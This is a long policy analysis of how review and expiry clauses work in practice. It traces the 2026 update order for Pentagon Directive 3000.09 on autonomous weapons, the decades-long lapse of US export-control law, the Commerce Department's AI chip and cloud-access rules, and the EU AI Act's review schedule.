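President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 long before its next ten-year date. On 5 June 2026 he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, which gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update. After that, the Department must review the directive annually "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems".

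The annual review improves on the older arrangements because it happens ten times as often as the ten-year relook and, unlike the Department's ordinary annual review, covers AI capabilities. A separate provision directs national security agencies to review their other AI guidance each year for the same reason. The order is also likely to get attention inside the Pentagon, because Instruction 5025.01 directs offices to give high priority to policies that the president, the Secretary or a statute requires.

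But the order sets no consequence for missing a deadline. It does not require the Department to publish its reviews or involve anyone from outside. If the Secretary does nothing, the 2023 directive continues, as a law with a review clause would.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Department does not seem to have announced a new version. It may have issued one without publishing it, which its rules allow. Otherwise the update is late and the 2023 safeguards still apply, and people who expected the new version to be weaker may well prefer that.

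There were reasons to expect an updated directive to loosen the rules. NSPM-11 says earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for rigorous testing, for AI systems that people can control, and for commanders to remain accountable. An updated directive could follow either set of instructions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the order came as the Pentagon was pushing to use AI in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. That push and the order's emphasis on speed make some loosening more likely than not, but only the text of an update could show whether it happened.

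How often a rule is reviewed does not determine which way it is revised. A yearly review gives officials ten chances a decade to update the definitions or shorten the tests. The officials who will carry out the review have orders to speed up adoption. Under the ten-year cycle, a single administration had fewer routine opportunities to rewrite the policy, though any Deputy Secretary could have ordered a revision at any time.

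Outside experts mostly want the update to address which systems the policy covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours tightening the existing definitions and keeping the overall framework. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further. It argues that the definition of a weapon system should now cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force.

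Suppose a program produces a list of two hundred targets and an officer approves it in ten minutes. The missiles that strike those targets count as semi-autonomous because a person selected every target, so they need no senior review. If the program is not part of a weapon, it needs no review either. Yet the software did most of the selecting. The 2012 definition still makes sense for a missile searching for a ship, but it misses this case, and the 2023 revision did not change it.

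### Congress responds

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Secretary Hegseth a week after the order, warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) listed some of his six questions, which the Secretary was to answer by 26 June. They included how the directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Department had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw American basing and overflight rights.

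A letter is only a request, but Congress has a stronger instrument in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it has passed every year for more than sixty years. The Institute for Law & AI calls the act one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. Because the act is annual, legislators can revisit the directive regularly without giving it an expiry date.

Both chambers took up the subject in their bills for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after the president's order. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the Department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the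 use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

The House committee's bill would direct the Pentagon to widen Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". The revision would bring the target-list software under the directive, which neither the ten-year review nor the president's order specifically required.

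The Senate bill would move the human judgment standard from a directive that the Deputy Secretary can rewrite into a statute that only Congress can change. The standard is so general that it is unlikely to become outdated, but it might not protect much for the same reason, since the Department would still have the first say on what level of judgment is appropriate. The House bill would fix the present gap in coverage and leave the details in the directive, where officials could quickly tighten or loosen them. Congress could adopt both. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw the bills as part of a wider effort by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

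Neither proposal had become law by late October. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged legislators to include strong limits in the final act.

Section 251 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 already requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change to the directive. If the Department did issue an update privately, the committees should know about it. A quiet edit like the one in 2017 would also be easier to notice today.

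Congress has since required the Department to report on how it applies the directive. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that Congress amended section 1066 a year later to cover waivers. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says a waiver report must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long the Department expects it to last. The reports go to the committees, not the public. But a waiver is the quickest way around the senior review, and an expected end date gives legislators a specific day to ask whether the urgent need has passed.

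## What happened when the law behind US export controls expired?

Congress took seventeen years to replace the Export Administration Act of 1979 after it expired for the last time in August 2001, whereas the Pentagon replaced Directive 3000.09 about two months after its original expiry date. The Act authorised US controls on *dual-use* exports, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its expiry date was meant to make Congress decide every few years whether to continue the controls. But exporters still needed licences after the Act lapsed, because presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force.

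### The lapses and revivals

Congress passed an Export Control Act in 1949 that was due to expire in 1951, and had little trouble renewing it seven times by 1965. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, found that these renewals left the law largely as it was. The first serious revision came in 1969, when relations with the Soviet Union were improving and American companies were complaining that European and Japanese competitors faced looser rules.

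Congress then began to miss its renewal deadlines. When the 1969 law lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute. The 1979 Act also lapsed. The U.S. Code's *Termination date* (2014) lists eight laws, passed between 1983 and 2000, that amended the clause setting its end date.

| Authority lapsed | Time without it | How the lapse ended |
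|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About nine months | Amendments in June 1977, which stopped treating a country's Communist status as decisive |
| Late 1983 | Weeks | Short extension |
| March 1984 | 15 months | Amendments to most of the Act's sections in July 1985 |
| September 1990 | Two and a half years | Temporary extension in March 1993 |
| 30 June 1994 | Five days | Extension to 20 August 1994 |
| August 1994 | Six years and three months | Extension in November 2000 |
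| August 2001 | 17 years | New permanent law in August 2018 |

Two of these extensions changed only the Act's expiry date. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-277* (1994) postponed it by seven weeks. The Senate passed the law on the day the Act was due to expire, and President Clinton signed it five days later.

The next extension came more than six years late. According to its title, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-508* (2000) provides for increased penalties, but its only provision changes the Act's expiry date from "August 20, 1994" to "August 20, 2001". The Senate had amended the House's bill, which may explain the mismatch. The extension revived the Act for nine months. Penalties did rise, because the Act had higher maximums than the emergency powers used in its place.

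### How presidents kept the regulations in force

From 1983, presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president regulate many kinds of international transactions after declaring a national emergency.

1. The president signed an executive order declaring an emergency. IEEPA requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and the threat that President George H. W. Bush named in 1990 was the expiry of the Export Administration Act itself.
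2. The president used the powers that the emergency unlocked to continue the existing export regulations. Officials kept the same list of controlled items and went on deciding licence applications.
3. The president renewed the emergency every year. As Trump, in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Continuation of the National Emergency*, explained in 2017, an emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice and sends it to Congress within 90 days of that date. The letter is two sentences long.

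Presidents sometimes acted before the law lapsed. Clinton declared an emergency on 19 August 1994, the day before the Act was due to expire, and George W. Bush declared one on 17 August 2001, three days before it was due to expire again. As a result, exporters never had a day when they could ship controlled goods freely.

The annual renewals put very little pressure on anyone. A president could renew the emergency with a signature, while opponents had to get a resolution through both houses to end it. Originally, the president could not veto that resolution. The Supreme Court later found this kind of arrangement unconstitutional, so Congress required a joint resolution instead, which the president can veto. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) reported in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that Congress did not try to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023, and that some experts consider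 the yearly renewals pro forma.

Congress had passed IEEPA to restrain the use of emergency powers. According to Casey and colleagues, it acted after committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Yet IEEPA was the legal basis for routine peacetime export licensing for all but about nine months of the 24 years from August 1994.

### What the substitute cost

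Emergency powers preserved the regulations but not everything in the Act. *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, 2003) lists what was lost during the lapse of the 1990s. The list draws on testimony from William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who had reason to stress the problems while Congress was considering a new law. But the differences in penalties were set by statute, and they were large.

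| Maximum penalty in 2003 | Under the 1979 Act | Under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty, national security controls | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Criminal fine for an individual | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Criminal fine for a company | $1 million, or five times the value of the exports | $50,000 |

A company that illegally sold $10 million of controlled equipment could be fined $50 million under the Act, but only $50,000 under IEEPA. Both laws allowed up to ten years in prison for individuals.

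Enforcement also became more awkward. When the Act lapsed, the Commerce Department's agents lost their police powers and had to be sworn in as special deputy US marshals to act as law enforcement officers. IEEPA did not explicitly authorize the rules that discouraged American companies from joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries. American diplomats were urging Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and China to strengthen their export control laws while the basic US law had expired.

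The Act had also generally barred judicial review of export control decisions, but a president cannot use IEEPA to limit the courts' jurisdiction. Exporters who wanted to challenge a decision may well have welcomed this. IEEPA also lacked the Act's explicit protection for information in licence applications. The publisher of the *St. Petersburg Times* and the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, each sued the Commerce Department for licensing records. Federal appeals courts ruled for the department in 2001 and 2003, so the harm was mainly years of uncertainty about whether companies' confidential information was safe.

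In 2007, Congress raised the maximum penalties under IEEPA without reviving the Act. By 2018, violators of the export regulations faced civil penalties of $250,000 and criminal penalties of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The increase was a sensible partial fix, but it also removed one of the best reasons to pass a new export control law.

The 1979 statute became outdated. Congress had written it for the Cold War, when the main worry was the Soviet bloc. An allied committee coordinated Western controls at the time, and its members could block one another's sales. That committee dissolved in 1994, and members of its successor have no such veto. The Act also required the Secretary of Defense to keep a list of militarily critical technologies to guide what the government should control. By 2013, according to a 2021 report by Fergusson and colleagues, government auditors had found that the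 Pentagon no longer updated the list and that officials were not using it for its original purpose.

Officials kept changing the regulations while the Act was expired. They reorganized them in 1996 and in 1997 published the first Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special scrutiny. The Obama administration later moved many less sensitive military parts from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's. Officials can still amend rules after the enabling law expires if they can find another power to do so.

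But officials could do only so much without Congress. The Obama administration also wanted a single licensing agency and a single control list, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* warned in 2010 that parts of the plan would need legislation. Neither goal was met. Some delays were unrelated to the missing statute. In 2009 the Commerce Department relaxed controls on thermal cameras of the kind firefighters use, which foreign suppliers already sold. An industry source said it had taken three years to get the department's attention and another three for it to reach agreement with the Pentagon.

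### The permanent law of 2018

Congress replaced the Act on 13 August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, passed as part of the annual defence policy law. Unlike every earlier export control statute since the war, the new one has no expiry date, so the enabling law moved from default expiry to default continuation. The Bureau of Industry and Security now cites the new Act as the basis for its principal powers, including those behind its controls on AI chips.

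A transition clause preserved thousands of licences and orders that the change of legal basis could have disrupted. According to the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* (2020), delegations, rules, regulations, orders, determinations and licences made under the old system remain in effect until officials modify, replace or revoke them under the new Act. An exporter with a valid licence on 12 August therefore still had one on 14 August. Pending licence applications and legal proceedings also carried over.

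The clause also kept outdated regulations in force. For example, the 1979 Act had required licences for certain police equipment, to keep it from governments that might use it for repression. The new Act dropped that requirement, but the regulation implementing it remained. Fergusson and colleagues observed that officials could now remove the control without asking Congress, but thought officials were unlikely to do so.

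The new law restored enforcement powers that were missing under the emergency powers. Commerce agents can make arrests, carry firearms and conduct undercover operations under the Act's own authority. Civil penalties rose to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Act also set up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies that need controls, and AI was among the fields the bureau considered. By June 2021 some members of Congress were complaining that this work was too slow, so a permanent mandate did not guarantee quick updates.

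Congress also gave up a second expiry date. Under the 1979 Act, controls imposed for foreign policy reasons, such as promoting human rights, lapsed after a year unless the president extended them and told Congress how they served American policy. The Secretary of Commerce also had to testify about them at least annually. The 2018 Act has no separate category of foreign policy controls and no yearly renewal. This makes planning easier for exporters but gives legislators fewer scheduled occasions to ask whether an old control is still useful.

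### An emergency that outlived its cause

The emergency declared in August 2001 continued even after Congress replaced the expired law, because the repeal did not cover three sections of the 1979 Act. Sections 11A, 11B and 11C impose sanctions on foreigners who breach multilateral export controls or help to spread missiles and chemical or biological weapons, and the president carries out those sanctions through IEEPA.

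The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025), which President Trump signed on 4 August 2025, cites these sanctions as a reason for continuing the emergency. President Biden's 2021 notice of the same title uses almost identical wording, and the opening sentences differ only in a legal citation.

The president renewed the national emergency again in 2026, for the twenty-fifth time in a row. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026) records the notification to Congress on 13 August, four days before the emergency's twenty-fifth anniversary. The sanctions may be worth keeping. Congress could give them a permanent basis in the 2018 Act, as it did for the export regulations, but the yearly deadline has not led it to do so.

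### Did the lapse put pressure on Congress?

The export controls continued after the law expired, Congress was slow to rewrite it, and the annual renewals of the emergency became routine. A supporter of expiry dates could still argue that the lapse eventually led to the 2018 Act, because legislators knew the controls had a weak legal basis and were uncomfortable with it. The supporter could add that a permanent 1979 Act might have gone unrevised for even longer.

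The early record partly supports this. The lapses of 1976 and 1984 each ended within about fifteen months, and both times Congress changed the law's substance as well as its expiry date. On 6 September 2001, less than three weeks after the Act expired, the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a full rewrite, which the Bush administration supported.

But the House never voted on its version. One committee reported the bill with 35 amendments, another amended it further, and it died at the end of that Congress. Members disagreed about a rule that would have lifted controls on items sold in large volumes, which some feared would free sensitive technology. The House passed a temporary extension of the old Act in November 2001, but the Senate did not act on it. Because IEEPA kept the regulations in force, neither chamber had to accept the other's bill. This fits the argument that renewal depends on what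 legislators think of the fallback, which here was close to the status quo.

The Senate's rewrite would also have expired, in September 2004, unless the president acted. According to Fergusson and colleagues' 2003 report, the president could have prevented the expiry either by reporting on how the Act was working and proposing reforms, or by certifying that it was satisfactory. The president would probably have certified it, since that is much less work than proposing reforms.

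Efforts at reform shrank as the years passed, which suggests that the lapse did not create steady pressure. The Congressional Research Service recorded that a member reintroduced the Senate's bill in the next Congress, where it got no action. A narrower 2005 bill to extend the old Act for two years got no consideration either. In the Congress of 2007 and 2008, nobody introduced a comprehensive rewrite. Legislators had begun to treat IEEPA, the substitute for the Act, as the established system. A 2009 bill proposed new enforcement powers for the regulations as they stood under IEEPA, without reviving the Act.

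Congress could still pass export control laws in this period when something other than the expiry prompted it. After a House committee revealed in 1998 that American satellite makers had improperly given missile design information to China, Congress moved satellite licensing to the State Department within a year. It did so through the annual defence policy law, as it would with the 2018 Act. The timing of the 2018 Act also suggests that Congress was responding more to worries about China than to a statute that had expired seventeen years earlier. Congress reformed the screening of foreign investment at the same time, and the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the new Act would close gaps through which AI and advanced semiconductors could reach Beijing.

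Expiry may still have had an effect. Reformers on both sides cited the weaknesses of IEEPA, and nobody can know what Congress would have done if the 1979 Act had been permanent. But permanence does not necessarily stop legislators from revising a law. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that a pending bill could raise fines again, only eight years after the last increase and with no deadline requiring Congress to act.

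The result also depended on IEEPA, a substitute that most laws lack. IEEPA covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, so a president could not readily use it to revive an expired law on how American companies test AI models at home. If such a law lapsed, companies' duties under it would probably end, and legislators would have to pass a new law or accept the gap.

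## How do export controls on chips and AI keep up with the technology?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change its export rules at any time. A 2018 law made its authority permanent and lets it skip the usual steps of publishing a proposal, taking comments and waiting before a change takes effect, so procedure is rarely the reason a chip rule is out of date. BIS has used different defaults for its rules, from performance limits with no end date to controls that lapse after a year.

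### Speed limits for computers

Until 2006, US export controls on powerful computers were based on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter needed a licence to send a computer above a certain speed to countries such as China, India or Russia. The limit continued by default until the president changed it, while ordinary computers got faster every year.

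In January 1996 the US government raised the level below which most computer exports needed no licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The limit for countries like Russia and China reached 28,000 in August 2000, GAO reported that year. In January 2002 the president announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000, which GAO also examined. The rise from 2,000 to 190,000 is a 95-fold increase in six years, or a doubling every eleven months, though the comparison is rough because the 1996 policy sorted countries into four tiers with different rules. Presidents revised the controls five times between July 1999 and January 2002, about every seven or eight months.

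They managed this pace without an expiry date, even though Congress had made changes a little harder. A 1998 defence law required a president who moved the limit to send Congress a justification. This had to cover, among other things, the military uses of computers at the new speeds and how those uses would affect national security.

The separate speed threshold on BIS's own control list changed more slowly. It stayed at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2003, almost two years after the president's announcement. According to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), a BIS notice, the bureau raised it to 190,000 to match a change the Wassenaar Arrangement had made a year earlier. Wassenaar is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, and it adds or changes entries on its common list only by consensus.

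The unit of measurement also went out of date. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* uses the term "high performance computer" for both single machines and clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers. A limit on the speed of one machine does little to stop a buyer who can link fifty slower ones, and raising the limit could not fix this. The president left it at 190,000 after 2002. According to GAO, he told Congress in February 2006 that he was replacing the formula.

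### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS returned to performance limits on 7 October 2022, this time for the chips used to train and run AI. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scored 624 × 8 = 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions.

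About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing power as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia later modified its faster H100 in the same way to make the H800.

BIS released a revised rule on 17 October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 became public, and it took effect a month later. The rule dropped the condition about data exchange, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also introduced *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to catch smaller chips that buyers could combine. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, and BIS added lower bands for less powerful chips.

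Eleven months is quick for a government, but the revision came too late to block the chips that Nvidia had already shipped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It scored 2,368, just under a cut-off of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which a chip with that score would have been controlled. It also had plenty of memory bandwidth, which matters a great deal for running a finished model and which the rule did not limit. News of the chip appeared in November 2023, but the government did not require a licence for it until April 2025, about seventeen months later. It imposed the requirement by writing to Nvidia rather than by changing the limits for everyone. In July 2025 it told the company that it would grant licences.

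The main limit of 4,800 has therefore lasted, but the largest loosening since 2022 came from a change in how BIS reviews licence applications. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and began to decide case by case. The new policy applied to chips with scores below 21,000, more than four times the licensing limit, if their memory bandwidth was also below a ceiling.

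These limits have the same default as the old MTOPS limits, but they fail differently. Computers outgrew the MTOPS limits as products got faster for reasons unrelated to export law, whereas engineers designed the A800 and the H20 to fit within the newer limits. A chip designer can see from a precise threshold exactly what to change, and a yearly update would give the designer a new target each year. Measuring more than one property helps, although the H20 shows that designers can still exploit a property that officials left out.

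### A one-year control on AI software for satellite images

Since 2012, BIS has been able to place temporary controls on technologies that are too new to have a place on its control list. It can put an item in the *0Y521 series* if the Commerce, Defense and State Departments agree that the item could give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The classification expires after one year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. If it expires, the item falls into a residual class called EAR99 and usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a prohibited user.

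The bureau used the procedure for AI on 6 January 2020. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain software anywhere except Canada. The software helps a user train a neural network to find objects such as vehicles or houses in satellite images and other geographical data. A program was covered only if it had a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" on them, and used that network to identify the object in new images.

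BIS may extend a temporary classification twice, for a year each time, but only if the government has proposed the control to a multilateral body such as Wassenaar. The condition makes sense because a control that only one country applies can send customers to foreign suppliers. The United States made its proposal within the first year and then waited for a decision.

- **January 2021:** BIS extended the control for a year. Wassenaar had not formally met in 2020 because of the pandemic.
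- **January 2022:** BIS extended it again, to 6 January 2023. BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explained that Wassenaar's limited discussions in 2021 had left too little time for the proposal.
- **January 2023:** The control expired. BIS later recorded that the United States had sought a multilateral control and had not obtained consensus.

Officials could have widened the definition at either extension, but both times they changed only the date. The bureau called the second extension "merely technical". The definition had begun to go out of date within the first year. In October 2020, researchers at Google showed that vision transformers, a different kind of network, could match or beat the best convolutional networks at classifying images when given enough training data. Software that trained only vision transformers would not have met the definition,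 however good it was at finding military vehicles.

BIS could have prevented the expiry. A classification can continue beyond three years if the under secretary who runs BIS determines that this is in the national security or foreign policy interest of the United States and BIS publishes a notice. The under secretary may have concluded that the control was pointless without allies, which would be a respectable reason to let it lapse. But BIS has to publish a notice only when it extends a classification, so it could let this one lapse without saying whether the software was still sensitive.

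BIS also left expired items in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, its official table of temporary items. As of January 2025, the table still listed the software, with its expiry date of 6 January 2023, and an epoxy resin designed to hide components from X-ray inspection, whose date had passed in November 2016. A copy that CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters, checked in June 2026 had the same two entries and showed no amendment since January 2022. An exporter who reads the dates can work out that neither item is still under temporary control, but one who overlooks them could be misled.

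### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

BIS restricts exports to many foreign companies by listing them by name, but a listed company can get round this by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. A subsidiary founded the following month would have come under the rule on its first day, without BIS having to identify it or add it to the list.

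The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year, during a trade truce between the United States and China.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension just in time to stop the restriction from returning. It filed the extension on the afternoon of 5 November and published it on 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end. The extension gave exporters only two more months of certainty, until 10 January 2027. The notice gave no reason for the extension or its length. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked it to the truce, which is by far the most likely explanation.

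This deadline forced a decision, as supporters of expiry would hope. But the decision was about diplomacy, and there is no sign that officials used it to examine how often listed companies still buy through subsidiaries. They did not consider the public comments on the original rule, leaving them for a later rulemaking. Kysar complains that renewals encourage lobbying, and here each new end date similarly gives the two governments another chance to trade the suspension for something else.

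### Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also brought the weights of some closed AI models, whose developers do not publish the weights, under export control for the first time. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the training threshold in the EU AI Act.

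The rule took effect on publication, but BIS gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it. On 13 May, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration's BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the bureau also promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement.

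The notice took eighteen months, and until then officials could in principle have started to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, described uncertainty over whether the parts of the rule that restated older guidance had been dropped too when BIS abandoned the rest. When the bureau removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips. Companies that had assumed since May 2025 that none of the rule applied were wrong about those two parts.

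### Four years to reach the cloud

The November 2026 rule also dealt with the much older problem of remote access to chips in foreign data centres. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explained that BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

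BIS's 2009 position probably mattered little at the time. It mattered much more after October 2022, when the government began restricting shipments of AI chips to China and renting them became the obvious alternative. BIS knew about the problem by October 2023, when it asked in a new rule for public comments on access through cloud providers. But it did not narrow its position until four years after the first chip limits.

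Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. "Large" means a combined score of more than 12 million, on the same scale as the 4,800 limit for a single chip. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also saw a risk that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand would pass advanced chips on, so the rule introduces licences for chips going to those countries, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

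The drafters avoided one weakness of the MTOPS limits by adding together the scores of data centres that share their work as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. But the 12 million figure is as fixed as the MTOPS limits were. It equals 2,500 chips scoring 4,800 each, or about 570 chips scoring 21,000 each. As chips improve, smaller installations will cross the limit, and the government will have to choose between raising it and processing licences for data centres it never meant to cover.

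A scandal seems to have finally prompted the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster mentioned worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress. Some legislators had wanted to act earlier. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control law. That same month, a House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress time to block a sale of advanced chips to China but let the sale proceed if Congress did nothing.

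The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was also less independent than its legal powers suggest, since an agency that is free to act at any time may still have to wait for the White House. BIS stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

### Does an agency that can act at any time need a clock?

| Rule | If nobody acts | How long change took | Direction |
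|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS limits | The limit stays | Seven or eight months between revisions, 1999 to 2002 | Looser |
| October 2022 chip limits | The limits stay | Eleven months from the A800 to the revised rule | Tighter |
| Limits that the H20 avoided | The chip stays outside them | Seventeen months to a licence requirement | Tighter, then looser |
| Remote access | It stays uncontrolled | Four years from the first chip limits | Tighter |
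| Satellite image software | The control lapses | Three years, with two unchanged renewals | Looser |
| Affiliates Rule | The suspension ends and the restriction returns | Six weeks to the suspension, then a year to its extension | Looser |
| AI Diffusion Rule | The rule stays in the regulations | Four months to non-enforcement, eighteen more to removal | Looser |

The rules with a timer kept up with the technology no better than the others. Officials extended the satellite software control without reconsidering its definition, and the decision on the affiliates rule followed the trade talks. The most responsive rules in the table, the MTOPS limits and the chip limits of 2022, had no timer.

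Who objects to a rule may better predict how quickly it is revised. Exporters lose sales when a control covers too much, and they complain to the government, as they did about the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies that profit from a gap in the controls have no reason to report it. That would explain why officials kept raising the MTOPS limits but took years to deal with remote access. The October 2023 revision is an exception, since BIS tightened the limits within a year against the interests of Nvidia, the largest chip designer. But Nvidia had announced the A800 publicly, so officials could learn about it without a complaint. Seven rules are too few to establish a pattern, and all of them were prominent.

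If this is right, a deadline is most useful for finding what a control misses, and it does not need to make the control expire. If the chip limits had lapsed in October 2024 because officials were busy or negotiators wanted a concession, Nvidia could have shipped its best chips to China, and no later rule would have brought them back. Requiring BIS to publish an answer would have carried less risk. BIS asked the public about cloud access in October 2023. A one-year deadline to adopt a rule or explain why none was needed would have put its reasoning on record two years before it acted. BIS might have used the explanation to avoid acting, but critics could then have challenged its reasoning.

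Congress has created one regular deadline, though it addresses a different problem. A law that President Trump signed in August 2025 requires BIS to report every year on applications to export to listed companies in China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo. The first report was due by 19 August 2026. Legislators of both parties had complained for years that the bureau answered their questions slowly and in too little detail, according to Morrison Foerster. The reports must cover who applied, what they wanted to export, its value and whether BIS approved. They should help Congress see how officials use their discretion, which matters more now that BIS decides on some powerful chips case by case.

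But a report on licence applications does not cover trade that needs no licence. In 2023 it would have omitted the A800, and before November 2026 it would have omitted a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. To find such cases, someone would have to compare the wording of the rules each year with the chips on sale and the ways of getting access to them. The 12 million limit would be a sensible place to start, since the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027 and BIS could still add a review date.

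## What do the EU AI Act's review clauses require?

Unlike most of the American chip rules, the EU AI Act sets dates by which officials must check whether the rules still fit the technology. But the Act still uses default continuation. Article 112 assigns the reviews to the European Commission, which is also the only body that can formally propose an amendment. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but they can't start the legislative process without one.

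### The review calendar

Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess two lists every year. Article 5 lists the AI practices that the Act bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which the Act allows under strict conditions. Article 112 also requires six less frequent reviews.

| Subject | First due | Repeats | What the Commission must assess |
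|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and high-risk uses | No fixed day | Every year | Whether to amend Article 5 or Annex III |
| Scope and supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Whether to widen or add areas in Annex III, change the list of systems with special transparency duties, or strengthen supervision |
| The AI Office, the Commission's AI department | 2 August 2028 | No | Whether it has enough powers and resources |
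| Energy-efficiency standards for general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Progress so far, and whether binding measures are necessary |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | Every three years | Whether they lead providers of lower-risk systems to follow the high-risk requirements |
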